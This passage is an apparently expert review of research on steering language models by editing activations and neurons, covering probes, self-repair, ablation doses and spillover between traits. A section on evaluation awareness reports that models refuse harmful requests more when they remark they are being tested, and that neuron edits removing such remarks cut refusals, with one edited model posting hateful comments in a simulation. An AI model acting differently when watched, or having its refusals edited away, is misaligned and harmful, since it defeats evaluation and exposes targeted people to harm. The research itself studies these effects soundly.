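If ordinary probes rely on directions that barely affect the output, one remedy is to exclude them. Shafran and Geva averaged the model's sensitivity over many texts, kept the 128 directions with the most capacity to change the output, and trained a linear probe, which they call a "causal probe", on only these.

Steering with causal probes raised the median score, which combines concept and fluency, by 118 per cent in Gemma, 57 in Qwen, 23 in Mistral and 17 in Llama. Detection accuracy fell only slightly, from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. So most of the information needed to recognise the concepts was available in directions that affect the output. Ordinary probes could use any of the model's thousands of dimensions, and nothing in their training favoured the directions that affect the output.

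Causal probes improved on ordinary probes, which were poor at steering. They often performed about as well as the mean difference, which takes one subtraction to calculate, so the results support the explanation more than they support a new steering method. Causal probes also select directions only for their capacity to affect the output, and a direction with a large effect can still favour the wrong tokens.

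### Where the approximation breaks down

Like the gradient-based scores for choosing neurons, the decomposition becomes less accurate as the edit grows. If the logit of the earlier token with a probability of 0.02 is raised by 4 instead, the formula predicts a probability of 0.10, while the softmax gives 0.53. For the token that started at 0.40, the same increase leads the formula to predict an impossible probability of 1.36, while the softmax gives 0.97.

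The slopes in $J$ can also change. A large push may switch on inactive neurons in later layers, or change which earlier tokens the attention heads draw on. Later layers may also partly cancel the push. The slopes already include how later layers respond to a small push, but those layers may respond differently to a large one.

Shafran and Geva found that capacity predicted the overall size of the change in the output well across a wide range of edit strengths. But that test used random directions and measured any change, whether or not it favoured a concept. When the text was fluent, about 94.5 per cent of the probability that an edit added went to the 2.5 per cent of tokens that had been most likely before the edit. In Llama, that is still about 3,200 tokens, so the restriction is looser than it sounds. Strong edits in Llama and Mistral moved substantial probability to previously unlikely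 tokens, but the text was no longer fluent at those strengths.

The visible output can also change abruptly while the probabilities change smoothly. In Gemma's JSON answers, a push of less than 2.5 left every code fence in place, and one of more than 3.5 removed them all. An edit that never changes the answer may therefore have come close to changing it. The Big Five edit of layer 16 had a targeted success rate near zero, but it may still have changed the label probabilities considerably.

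Setting thousands of neurons to their highest recorded values is probably well outside the range where the slopes are reliable. Researchers could still calculate the three factors beforehand to check whether the first small step of the edit would shift the output as intended, but they have to run the edited model to find out what the full edit does.

### An error signal that did not correct errors

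Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct away from wrong answers to medical exam questions. Liu focused on "overthinking" errors, meaning wrong answers to questions the model usually gets right (at least 6 of 10 sampled answers correct). A probe could distinguish these errors from correct answers with 82 per cent accuracy. It could distinguish them from other errors with only 71.6 per cent accuracy, while always guessing the larger group would give 66.7 per cent.

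Liu tested 29 versions of fixed linear steering, using mean differences, probe weights and combinations of several directions or layers. Most were tested on all 1,273 questions of the test set. None reliably improved accuracy. The largest gain was 1.8 percentage points, well within chance, and a few versions clearly lowered accuracy. Steering along a direction common to all types of error lowered it by 12.1 points. The probe's confidence on a question did not help predict the effect of steering on that question (the correlation was −0.002).

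The pushes did change the output, altering 38 to 56 per cent of the answers in three versions that Liu examined more closely. One targeted version corrected 32 per cent of the wrong answers but made 17 per cent of the right ones wrong. Because there were more right answers to begin with, the two effects cancelled out. In Shafran and Geva's terms, there was enough capacity but poor alignment.

Liu argues that the error signal is entangled with the computation that solves the task. About 88 per cent of the overthinking direction coincided with the direction common to all errors. Removing it from the residual stream lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference on average. Liu acknowledges that the direction might instead be a necessary part of correct reasoning.

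Another explanation is that the probe read the model's state after it had finished its answer. A probe for overthinking had a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the two classes) of 62 per cent at that point but only 54 per cent before the answer began, and chance is 50 per cent. Much of the signal may therefore be a consequence of the reasoning having gone wrong, in which case changing the signal would not correct the reasoning.

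The target is also a problem when it has no stable set of associated words. "Cooking" has one, but the correct answer to an exam question may be any of several letters. Always raising the logit of "C" helps only when C is correct. The steered models drifted towards one dominant letter, which made up 33 to 52 per cent of their answers. Refusals, by contrast, tend to start with the same few words. When Liu used the same code to steer towards refusal, refusals on 50 borderline prompts rose from 4 to 9, so the method was working.

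An edit that adapts to the text should do better, and Liu found some evidence that it does. He trained a small neural network to calculate a different edit for each state of the model. This raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 wrong answers but making 104 right ones wrong (p = 0.025). The result fits the finding that the best direction varies between contexts, although the gain was small and the edits still changed many right answers to wrong ones.

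### From directions to sets of neurons

All of these experiments pushed the residual stream along a single direction, except for Liu's trained network and the experiment that zeroed 500 neurons in Gemma. If an edit changes a set of neurons at one layer and one token position, the decomposition applies directly to the combined push from their write vectors, provided that push is small enough. The edit sets the neurons to fixed activations, but their original activations depend on the text, so the direction of the push varies somewhat. The percentages don't carry over, because Shafran and Geva measured them for mean differences, and a boosted set of neurons may have a quite different capacity and alignment.

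When an edit spans several layers, the layers' effects must also roughly add up. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) points out that neurons in the same MLP layer compute their activations independently from the same input, so changing one doesn't alter the others at that position. Neurons in different layers do interact, because an early edit changes the input to later layers. Measurements on Llama-3.1-8B showed a 4.1-fold separation between same-layer and cross-layer effects. Adding up the layers' separate effects could therefore be badly misleading for the whole-model Big Five edit.

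For an edit to one layer, the choice of neurons may matter less than the values they are set to. Llama 3's residual vector has 4,096 dimensions, and the edit to layer 16 changed about 4,300 neurons. Unless their write vectors are unusually redundant, some combination of activations would produce almost any change to the residual vector, including one well aligned with the target label, though the activations might have to be extreme. Boosting uses only one combination, which Harada and Hamada chose from past activations without reference to the output. Although boosting failed, the same neurons might still control the label if set to other values.

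Poor alignment can also affect individual neurons. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) identified 27,122 neurons whose activity distinguished literary prose from AI-generated text. Removing such neurons often made the model's own prose more literary. Perhaps they respond to literary features but make the next word less likely to have those features. Boosting them could therefore make the prose less literary.

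## Whether the rest of the network cancels the change

When an edit changes the probe's output but not the model's answer, researchers often suggest that the rest of the model compensated for the edit, as Harada and Hamada do for their Big Five results. "Compensation" can mean at least three things, each with a different remedy.

Suppose a researcher pushes the model's representation of a sentence about sport towards "cooking" in layer 16, and the model still answers "sport". The cause may be *dilution*, or later components may have counteracted the edit (*self-repair*). It may also be *redundancy*, where unedited parts of the model already carry the information that the sentence is about sport, and later layers use it.

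*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) has a formula that helps to separate them. If someone adds a vector $v$ with strength $\alpha$ after layer $\ell$, the final residual vector is

$$h_L(\alpha) = h_\ell + \alpha v + R(\alpha)$$

where $R(\alpha)$ is the sum of everything that later layers add. Without the edit that sum is $R(0)$, so the later layers' reaction is $R(\alpha) - R(0)$. Self-repair means that this difference works against the edit. Under dilution it is close to zero, and $\alpha v$ is small compared with the rest. Under redundancy, the later layers go on adding support for "sport", much as they did before.

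Dilution is the easiest to check, by dividing the length of the edit by the length of the residual vector. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports such a ratio, and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the strength of its edits as a fraction of the current vector's length, because these lengths vary so much with depth that one fixed strength could be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. Harada and Hamada don't report the ratio. Their edit to layer 16 was large enough to switch the probe at that layer, so any dilution must have happened afterwards, as about thirty attention and MLP blocks added their outputs.

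### The Hydra effect

Most of the evidence for self-repair comes from removing components. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport a given athlete plays. They replaced a whole attention layer's output at the last token with the same layer's output on other prompts, and measured the logit of the model's top answer.

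A layer's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to that logit. Its total effect is how much the logit changes when the layer's output is replaced and later layers can respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer could also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

When an attention layer that promoted the top answer was removed, later layers compensated in two ways. In the examples McGrath and colleagues show, a later attention layer increased its contribution, which is why they named the effect after the Hydra, the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit (they call this erasure), also lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost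 logit. The response was also fairly regular, and at layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the removed layer's direct effect and the later response explained 92 per cent of the variance.

### Single heads, normalisation and erasure neurons

Removing an entire layer is drastic, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed one attention head at a time, on ordinary text and in several families of models. They define self-repair as

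$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where DE is the head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token. If a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the logit rose after the removal. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single clear mechanism was unlikely to explain self-repair, and identified two that contribute to it.

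One mechanism is the normalisation before the unembedding. Removing a head usually shortens the residual vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution counts for more. This made up for roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though that figure is only indicative. It can't explain the Big Five result, because Llama 3's final normalisation rescales all the logits in the same proportion. The targeted success rate depends only on which label comes first, and rescaling doesn't change that. Normalisation before earlier blocks could still matter, because it changes what those blocks compute.

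In the other mechanism, individual neurons erase part of a head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron that responds to the head's output subtracts 0.7. If the head is removed, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons can account for much of this erasure. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most important one made up for at least 10 per cent of a particular head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases examined. But the neurons involved differ between prompts. For one head in a small model, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16 per cent of tokens.

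Self-repair may also be weaker in larger models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed heads that retrieve a name from earlier in a sentence, such as "Mary" to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In a model with 410 million parameters, these heads had contributed 0.80 logits to the right name's lead over the wrong one, but removing them didn't shrink the lead. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, they had contributed 0.83 logits and removing them shrank the lead by 0.56, so the rest of the network cancelled only about a third of the damage. If the same were true of boosting neurons in Llama 3, which is of similar size, most of the edit's effect would survive.

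### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) that much apparent self-repair comes from later units that always oppose an earlier signal, even in the unedited model, rather than from a response to damage. On their account, weakening the signal also weakens the opposition, which looks like recovery.

They tested this on four models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model used in the Big Five edits. Each model judged whether a statement was true or false, and every true statement had a false partner that differed in one attribute. In Llama, giving a single neuron in layer 18 the activation it has on the partner statement removed 53 per cent of the model's preference for the correct verdict.

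To compare different edits to such a neuron, they place them on one scale. Let $a$ be the neuron's activation on a statement, $a'$ its activation on the partner, $m$ the midpoint between them, and $\Delta = a' - a$. Setting the activation to $v$ then gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

The dose is +1 if the neuron keeps its normal value, −1 if it takes the partner's value, and 0 at the midpoint, where it no longer distinguishes true from false.

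Suppose the neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Zeroing it gives a dose of −2, which signals "false" more strongly than the false statement itself does (−1). If another pair has activations of 3 and 2.8, zeroing gives a dose of −29. Replacing the activation with a dataset average of 2 gives a dose of 0, or no information, for the first pair but −9 for the second. Zeroing or averaging a neuron across a thousand texts therefore applies doses that vary from text to text and that the experimenter did not choose.

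Ahmad and colleagues then varied the dose and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the correct verdict. (The units were single neurons and similar directions, chosen because they promote or suppress words related to truth.) A backup that switches on after damage should stay flat and then rise. Instead, the contributions roughly followed a line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

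Here "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the edited neuron. If own is 1 and $\gamma$ is −3, the unit contributes −2 in the normal model and +1 at a dose of 0. Someone who saw only these two points might conclude that the unit had compensated for the edit.

The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units: 52 "counterweights", which had a negative slope, and 16 "relays", which reinforce the signal. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. This shows that the response is smooth, though other smooth curves might fit too. The experiment covers only one task, and the ratio of counterweights to relays could differ among units chosen another way.

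Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, explain the same phenomenon by dormant backups becoming active. They used GPT-2 Small and the Mary-and-John task, where removing the three main heads only lowers the right name's lead from 2.57 to 2.29. After the removal, eight backup heads roughly triple their combined contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues held those eight at their normal outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57, so the backups do account for part of the repair. But these backups were already contributing before the removal, and their response grew as more of the main heads were removed, which also fits the dose account. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads their edit could reach in this circuit followed their line, all as counterweights. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup is possible and that measurements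 of the intact model could miss it, so the two accounts may hold for different components.

### From removing to boosting

The disagreement matters more for boosting than for removal. A backup that responds to a missing signal would not obviously counteract an extra one, though the suppression half of the Big Five edit might activate it. A counterweight should counteract boosting too, because it supports the original verdict more strongly as an edit pushes the earlier neuron towards the opposite one. Ahmad and colleagues found that this response levels off beyond a dose of −1, so a strong enough boost might still overcome it.

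Two other experiments suggest that models do counteract additions. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that a layer's output often points partly against the output of the layer before it. Its experiment scaled the earlier layer's contribution to the next layer's input from zero to twice its normal size, and the strength of this opposition changed roughly in proportion.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, added concept vectors to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared the edited and unedited streams at later layers. The cosine similarity between the two rose back towards 1, which could happen just because later layers add similar material to both. But the difference between the streams, measured along the added vector, also shrank exponentially. Each layer adds to the stream without replacing it, so this difference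 can only shrink if later layers write in the opposite direction.

The edit still affected the output. Hahami and colleagues added a vector to one of ten sentences in an early layer and asked the model which sentence they had altered. It answered correctly up to 88 per cent of the time. Later layers had evidently moved some of the information into other directions before the original trace faded. A shrinking trace is therefore evidence that later layers react to the edit, but it doesn't prove that they cancel its effect on the answer.

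### Several neuron sets for one answer

Redundancy can separately make control harder or easier. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested for redundancy among MLP neurons by selecting groups of 12 and measuring the effect of all 4,096 subsets of each group.

In the main experiment, three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters answered two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons at the last token with the values they had for the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The generated answer then began with the intermediate step in 26 of 32 cases. Editing 12 random neurons never made the model prefer the intermediate step.

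Often a few of the 12 neurons were enough. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that made "Simba" more likely than "Scar" had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group worked, two subsets with no neurons in common each worked alone. This was much more common when the model's initial preference for the right answer was weak (13 of 15 cases) than when it was strong (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the dividing line between weak and strong after seeing some of the results.

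Like the different sets of rows that can each make Llama refuse, these subsets give a researcher several ways to produce the same output, which helps with steering. Redundancy could block a Big Five edit only if neurons outside the edited set, or earlier token positions, kept supplying the original domain. Yavuz's experiment doesn't measure this second kind of redundancy, but it shows that a small edit to MLP neurons can change a model's answer despite the model's capacity to compensate.

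Yavuz also found a case that shows the problem with zeroing. In a smaller model that answered multiple-choice questions about capitals, zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the right answer's lead by 27 per cent, while zeroing random ones had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activations hardly varied between questions, so zeroing them had removed a nearly constant signal that the model relied on. There was no evidence that they carried information about any particular capital.

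### Measuring compensation in the Big Five experiment

No one has run the equivalent tests on boosted Big Five neurons. Most studies of self-repair removed attention heads or layers, whereas the whole-model edit overwrote MLP neurons, so only the attention heads and the remaining neurons could change in response. After the edit to layer 16 alone, every later component could change in response, and the label almost never changed. The later layers may have compensated, or the smaller edit may have been too weak.

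Researchers could start by tracking the probe's reading through the layers after the edit. Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Clocks*, did this for models that write by gradually filling in masked words. At layer 6, they shifted the internal signal for how much of the text was complete, then read it with a separate probe at each later layer. By the last layers, the readings had mostly returned to normal, except after extreme shifts. However, the masked words were still in the text, so later layers may have recomputed the right value from it, which would be redundancy rather than a reaction to the edit. The Big Five prompt has the same complication, because later layers can still attend to the statement.

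The second step is to follow the label. Let $g$ be the logit of the target domain minus the logit of the true one. Adapting the accounting that Gupta and colleagues used for removed heads, one can split the change in $g$ after an edit to layer 16 into

$$\Delta g = d + \sum_k r_k + n$$

where $d$ is what the edited neurons add directly through their write vectors, $r_k$ is the change in what later block $k$ adds, and $n$ is the effect of the final normalisation. Suppose $\Delta g$ is 0.5 and the target needed 5 to win. If $d$ is 3 and the later blocks contribute −2.5, they have cancelled most of the edit. If $d$ is 0.5 and they contribute nothing, there was little to cancel. The label is the same in both cases, but the causes differ:

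| Explanation | Direct effect $d$ | Change in later blocks | What should move the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-repair | Favours the target | Favours the true label | Holding later blocks at their unedited outputs |
| Dilution | Favours the target, but too small | Near zero | A larger edit in the same direction |
| Redundancy | Favours the target | Near zero, as they keep supporting the true label | Also blocking later attention to the statement |
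| Poorly aligned write vectors | Near zero or negative | Near zero | Other neurons, or other values for the same ones |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and dilution and redundancy overlap because the other copies are part of what outweighs the edit. Holding later blocks at their unedited outputs blocks components that pass the edit on as well as those that counteract it, so a researcher would have to hold small groups of components in turn to tell them apart. Repeating the experiments with random edits of the same length would show whether the later layers counteract steering toward the target domain in particular or any large disturbance.

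## Why other concepts move too

An edit that reaches the output can still change the wrong concept. When Harada and Hamada pushed statements towards Agreeableness, Llama 3 often answered "Extraversion". Such spillover has at least four possible causes. Researchers usually try to prevent it by choosing neurons or directions that don't overlap, which addresses only one of them.

### Four routes from one concept to another

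The most obvious cause is a neuron that responds to both the target concept and another one. Boosting it to strengthen the target also reproduces part of the model's usual pattern for the other concept.

Separate neurons can also have similar write vectors. Suppose one neuron responds only to statements about Agreeableness and another only to statements about Extraversion. The table gives what each adds to three label logits per unit of activation, and what happens when a researcher boosts the Agreeableness neuron on the statement "Worries a lot":

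| | "Negative Emotionality" | "Agreeableness" | "Extraversion" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness neuron, per unit | 0 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Extraversion neuron, per unit | 0 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| Logits before the edit | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Logits after raising the Agreeableness neuron by 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The edit raises the intended label by 2 points but raises "Extraversion" by 3, so the model answers "Extraversion". The neuron sets for the two labels do not overlap, and a neuron from each set could have perfect average precision, since that metric does not take write vectors into account.

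Even if the write vectors are at right angles, later layers may turn different internal changes into the same output. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) looked for five separate traits of an AI agent, such as autonomy and risk calibration, but steering mostly changed one behavior, whether the model asked the user before acting. Such convergence is more likely when there are few possible answers. With five labels, any edit that moves the answer away from the correct label must produce one of the other four.

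Finally, another concept can become the answer by default. Suppose the true label has a logit of 3, "Extraversion" has 2 and "Agreeableness" has 0. An edit lowers the true label's logit by 1.5 and raises that of "Agreeableness" by 1.5, as intended. Both are now 1.5, so "Extraversion" becomes the top answer with its unchanged logit of 2.

### Why Extraversion?

Harada and Hamada favour the first route, the neurons that Extraversion shares with other domains. But the overlap they measured was far below chance. Even at half the chance level, two domains would share only about one in twenty of their top 10 per cent of neurons. Harada and Hamada don't report the overlap for the top 30 per cent, which the edits used.

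Something besides shared neurons must favour the "Extraversion" label when an edit targets Agreeableness. Such an edit boosts all of the selected Agreeableness neurons but only a few of those selected for Extraversion. The overlap is also symmetric, so if it were enough to turn an Agreeableness edit into "Extraversion", the reverse edit should often produce "Agreeableness", but edits towards Extraversion caused fairly little spillover.

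A default bias toward the Extraversion label would explain both the drift and the high success rate of edits aimed at Extraversion. Suppression alone scattered the probe's labels over the remaining domains, which seems to count against this explanation. But Harada and Hamada trained the probe on 12 statements from each domain, so it was unlikely to favor one. The model's own output step had no such balanced training, and they don't report how suppression alone affects the generated label.

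Models do have defaults of other kinds. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) tried to strengthen 53 traits in the writing of two models. In one model, steering raised the score for "hyperbolic" by 42 points but slightly lowered the score for "respectful", which the model already showed without steering. When two traits were combined, the result depended on whether each was already a default. This support is only indirect, because writing respectfully by default is quite different from choosing one label by default.

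On balance, a default preference, perhaps together with similar write vectors, looks more likely to me than shared neurons alone, but the published data can't settle it. These tests could:

| Test | If shared neurons cause the drift | If similar write vectors do | If a default answer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit random neurons instead | Little drift | Little drift | Drift to "Extraversion" |
| Leave the shared neurons out of the edit | Drift shrinks | Drift remains | Drift remains |
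| Give the unedited model a neutral statement | No clear favourite | No clear favourite | "Extraversion" leads |

The second test needs its own control, because leaving neurons out makes the edit smaller. A researcher would have to compare the result with that of an edit that leaves out the same number of unshared neurons.

### Evaluation awareness and refusal

Feng and colleagues measured how much each of several routes contributed to one case of spillover. They studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The chain of thought sometimes includes a statement that the request looks like a test, and earlier work had found that the models refuse harmful requests more often when it does.

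Feng and colleagues looked for the neurons behind these remarks by comparing each neuron's activations on sentences containing a remark with its activations on the rest of the same chain of thought. They ranked the neurons by the absolute value of Cohen's d and fixed each of the top neurons at its mean activation on the other sentences. They applied this edit to every token of the prompt, the reasoning and the answer.

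Between 12.6 and 51.8 per cent of runs contained such a remark, depending on the model and benchmark. Fixing 5,000 of about 1.77 million neurons cut that share to at most 1.4 per cent. As a control, the researchers fixed random neurons at their own means, matching the number and depth of the original set but drawing from outside the 50,000 with the highest scores. This had little effect, so the drop came from which neurons they chose, not from their number or depth.

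Refusals also fell in QwQ-32B, an open model from the Qwen family. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents, fixing 10,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate from 31.0 to 22.3 per cent. One task was to post hateful comments about refugees. The unedited model refused, but a version with 30,000 fixed neurons posted them in the simulated environment.

The spillover grew with the size of the edit. Fixing 1,000 neurons removed many of the remarks and left refusals close to normal. Beyond 5,000, hardly any remarks were left to remove, but refusals kept falling. An edit can therefore be larger than necessary, and the excess may produce mostly side effects.

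A steering direction did worse by this standard. Pushing QwQ-32B away from evaluation awareness lowered refusals on AgentHarm to 23.1 per cent, about as much as fixing 10,000 neurons did, but reduced the remarks only from 14.0 to 11.0 per cent of runs. The neuron edit reduced them to 1.5 per cent.

### Where the refusals went

The edit could lower refusals by removing the remark about the test from the chain of thought, since the model's answer depends on the text before it. It could also weaken the model's unstated recognition that it is being tested, or change some other internal state that affects refusal. Or the neurons' write vectors could promote refusal directly, so that changing the activations reduces this contribution to the residual stream.

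Feng and colleagues first looked at questions on which QwQ-32B made no such remark, with or without the selected neurons fixed. Refusals on these questions still fell from 56.5 to 46.4 per cent with 30,000 neurons fixed, compared with 54.5 per cent for the random control, so missing remarks can't explain the drop.

They then isolated the write vectors' contribution. For each layer, they computed a refusal direction, the mean difference between prompts the model refuses and prompts it complies with. If $\Delta$ is the change that the edit makes to an MLP block's output and $\hat r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the modified edit makes the change

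$$\Delta' = \Delta - (\hat r \cdot \Delta)\,\hat r$$

Suppose the original edit moves the output by −2 along the refusal direction and by 3 along a perpendicular direction. The modified edit removes the −2 and keeps the 3. The modified edit suppressed the remarks about as well as the original.

Let $\rho_A$ be the refusal rate without an edit, $\rho_B$ the rate with the plain edit and $\rho_C$ the rate with the modified one. The total change then splits into

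$$\rho_B - \rho_A = (\rho_C - \rho_A) + (\rho_B - \rho_C)$$

The last bracket is the effect of the write vectors' refusal component, because the two edits differ only in that component. Feng and colleagues split the other bracket by whether the unedited run contained a remark.

On SorryBench, a set of 440 harmful requests, the three rates for 10,000 neurons were 59.7, 54.0 and 57.3 per cent. The plain edit cost 5.7 points of refusals, and preserving the refusal component restored 3.3 of them. Across three sizes of edit, the shares were:

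| Neurons fixed | Total fall in refusals | Runs that had contained a remark | Other runs | Refusal component of the write vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.1 points | 10% | 39% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 5.7 points | 4% | 39% | 57% |
| 20,000 | 9.3 points | 5% | 47% | 48% |

About half of the spillover therefore came directly from the write vectors. The estimate for 5,000 neurons is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 0 to 97 per cent. The intervals for the two larger edits are 35 to 83 per cent and 31 to 64 per cent. When Feng and colleagues used a single refusal direction for all layers, the share was 35 per cent in one case and 55 per cent in another, so it also depends on how one defines the direction.

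The 4 to 10 per cent figure is an upper limit on the effect of the missing text, because the edit also weakened any unstated awareness in those runs. It is probably also too high because the model samples its words, so some runs would have lost both the remark and the refusal in an unedited rerun. However, only about 9 per cent of the unedited SorryBench runs contained a remark, so the text could matter more on a benchmark where such remarks are common.

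The column for other runs is the hardest to interpret. These runs contained no remark for the edit to remove, so the fall may be due to unstated awareness or to any other effect of the edit outside the refusal direction.

A few neurons had write vectors that pointed strongly along or against the refusal direction. Feng and colleagues counted a neuron as strongly aligned if its cosine with that direction, ignoring the sign, was among the top 0.1 per cent in its layer. Such neurons were 4.1 to 6.5 times as common in the selected sets as in matched random ones, but there were only 111 among the 30,000. The average cosine was 0.0128 in the selected sets and 0.0120 in the random ones, so the average alone would have shown almost no overlap with refusal. Leaving the 111 neurons out of the edit might prevent some of the spillover, although thousands of weakly aligned neurons could still have a large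 combined effect.

A large edit, even to random neurons, can evidently shift a probe for another concept a long way without a comparable change in behaviour. Feng and colleagues trained a probe to detect unstated evaluation awareness and applied it to prompts, before the model had written anything. Fixing 30,000 selected neurons lowered the probe's score by 1.98, but fixing 30,000 random ones as a control also lowered it by 1.07. Random edits of any size changed refusals by no more than 2 points on the questions without remarks.

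### Making trait directions orthogonal

If spillover comes from overlapping directions, making the directions orthogonal (at right angles) should remove it. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) tested this in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* with steering directions for the Big Five personality traits. They steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct toward and away from each trait, asked interview-style questions, and had GPT-4o-mini score the replies from 1 to 5 on all five traits.

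The table gives the difference in score between upward and downward steering in Llama, with the original directions and after a procedure that reduced every cosine between them to practically zero. (Neuroticism is another name for Negative Emotionality.)

| Steered trait | Original: that trait | Original: most affected other trait | Orthogonal: that trait | Orthogonal: most affected other trait |
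|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | Neuroticism, −3.5 | 2.9 | Neuroticism, −3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | Neuroticism, −2.9 | 2.9 | Agreeableness, 2.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | Neuroticism, −3.1 | 3.0 | Neuroticism, −2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | Conscientiousness, 2.8 | 3.7 | Neuroticism, −3.1 |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | Agreeableness, −3.1 | 3.2 | Agreeableness, −3.1 |

The procedure removed the geometric overlap between the directions, but the average largest side effect fell only from 3.1 to 2.9, and the text became less fluent. The side effects may have persisted partly because the new directions were close to the old ones, retaining 83 to 94 per cent of their signal by the paper's measure. Later layers could also have mapped the separate directions to the same changes in the text.

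The exact size of these side effects is uncertain. The judge scored every trait from the same replies, and it may have given a cheerful reply better marks on several traits at once, which could also hide a real improvement. Nearly all the published averages are multiples of an eighth, a ninth or a tenth, so each probably rests on only eight to ten replies.

*Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) reports milder interference, with steering usually moving the intended Big Five trait the most. The side effects on other traits matched human trait correlations in only 46 per cent of cases, and no model matched the human pattern throughout.

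Removing overlap between concepts more thoroughly can destroy the intended effect. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) steered how models describe their own attitude to risk. When the researchers removed the components shared with one other kind of self-report at a time, the steering kept 72 per cent of its effect on average. When they removed all the shared components together, it kept 7 per cent, with an interval that included zero, so almost all of the control had come through components that also served other self-reports.

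### Setting a trait instead of pushing it

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, did reduce interference in the output. Llama 2 7B Chat chose between two answers to questions about traits such as seeking power and coordinating with other AI systems. The directions for these two traits had a cosine similarity of 0.87. The researchers steered two traits at once and measured how much the score for one varied as they changed how strongly they steered the other. For strongly correlated pairs, this variation averaged 1.51 when they simply added the directions and 0.83 with their method.

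The method gives each trait a coordinate and sets that coordinate to a target value. It still pushes the residual vector along each trait's original direction, despite the word "orthogonal" in its name. If $u_j$ is the direction for trait $j$, changing its coordinate by $\delta_j$ adds $\delta_j u_j$ to the residual vector, so the directions still overlap in the residual stream. The method adjusts the size of each push according to the vector's current position and how much the directions overlap.

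Most of the improvement seems to come from setting a value. When Ogasawara and colleagues set the two traits one after the other, without the orthogonal coordinates, the variation was 0.98 if they set the measured trait first and 0.36 if they set it second. The average, 0.67, is lower than 0.83. For wealth-seeking and myopia, whose directions were already almost orthogonal, the full method still cut the variation in the wealth-seeking score from 0.57 to 0.22. The orthogonal coordinates mainly made the order of the two edits irrelevant.

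Ogasawara and colleagues acknowledge that considerable interference remained. They tried to make the model less sycophantic (less inclined to agree with the user regardless of the facts) while keeping it warm. Without steering, the model preferred the warm answer in 61.5 per cent of cases. Steering against sycophancy alone reduced this to 26.5 per cent. Also steering towards warmth raised it to 30 per cent with ordinary steering and 43 per cent with their method. Some of the interference may be unavoidable, since many of their example replies showed both traits.

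Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, looked at a related problem, in which an earlier edit makes a later one less effective. They trained each direction on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations that they had already pushed along the earlier directions. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they aimed for high Extraversion, high Neuroticism and low Agreeableness:

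| | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Directions trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Directions trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

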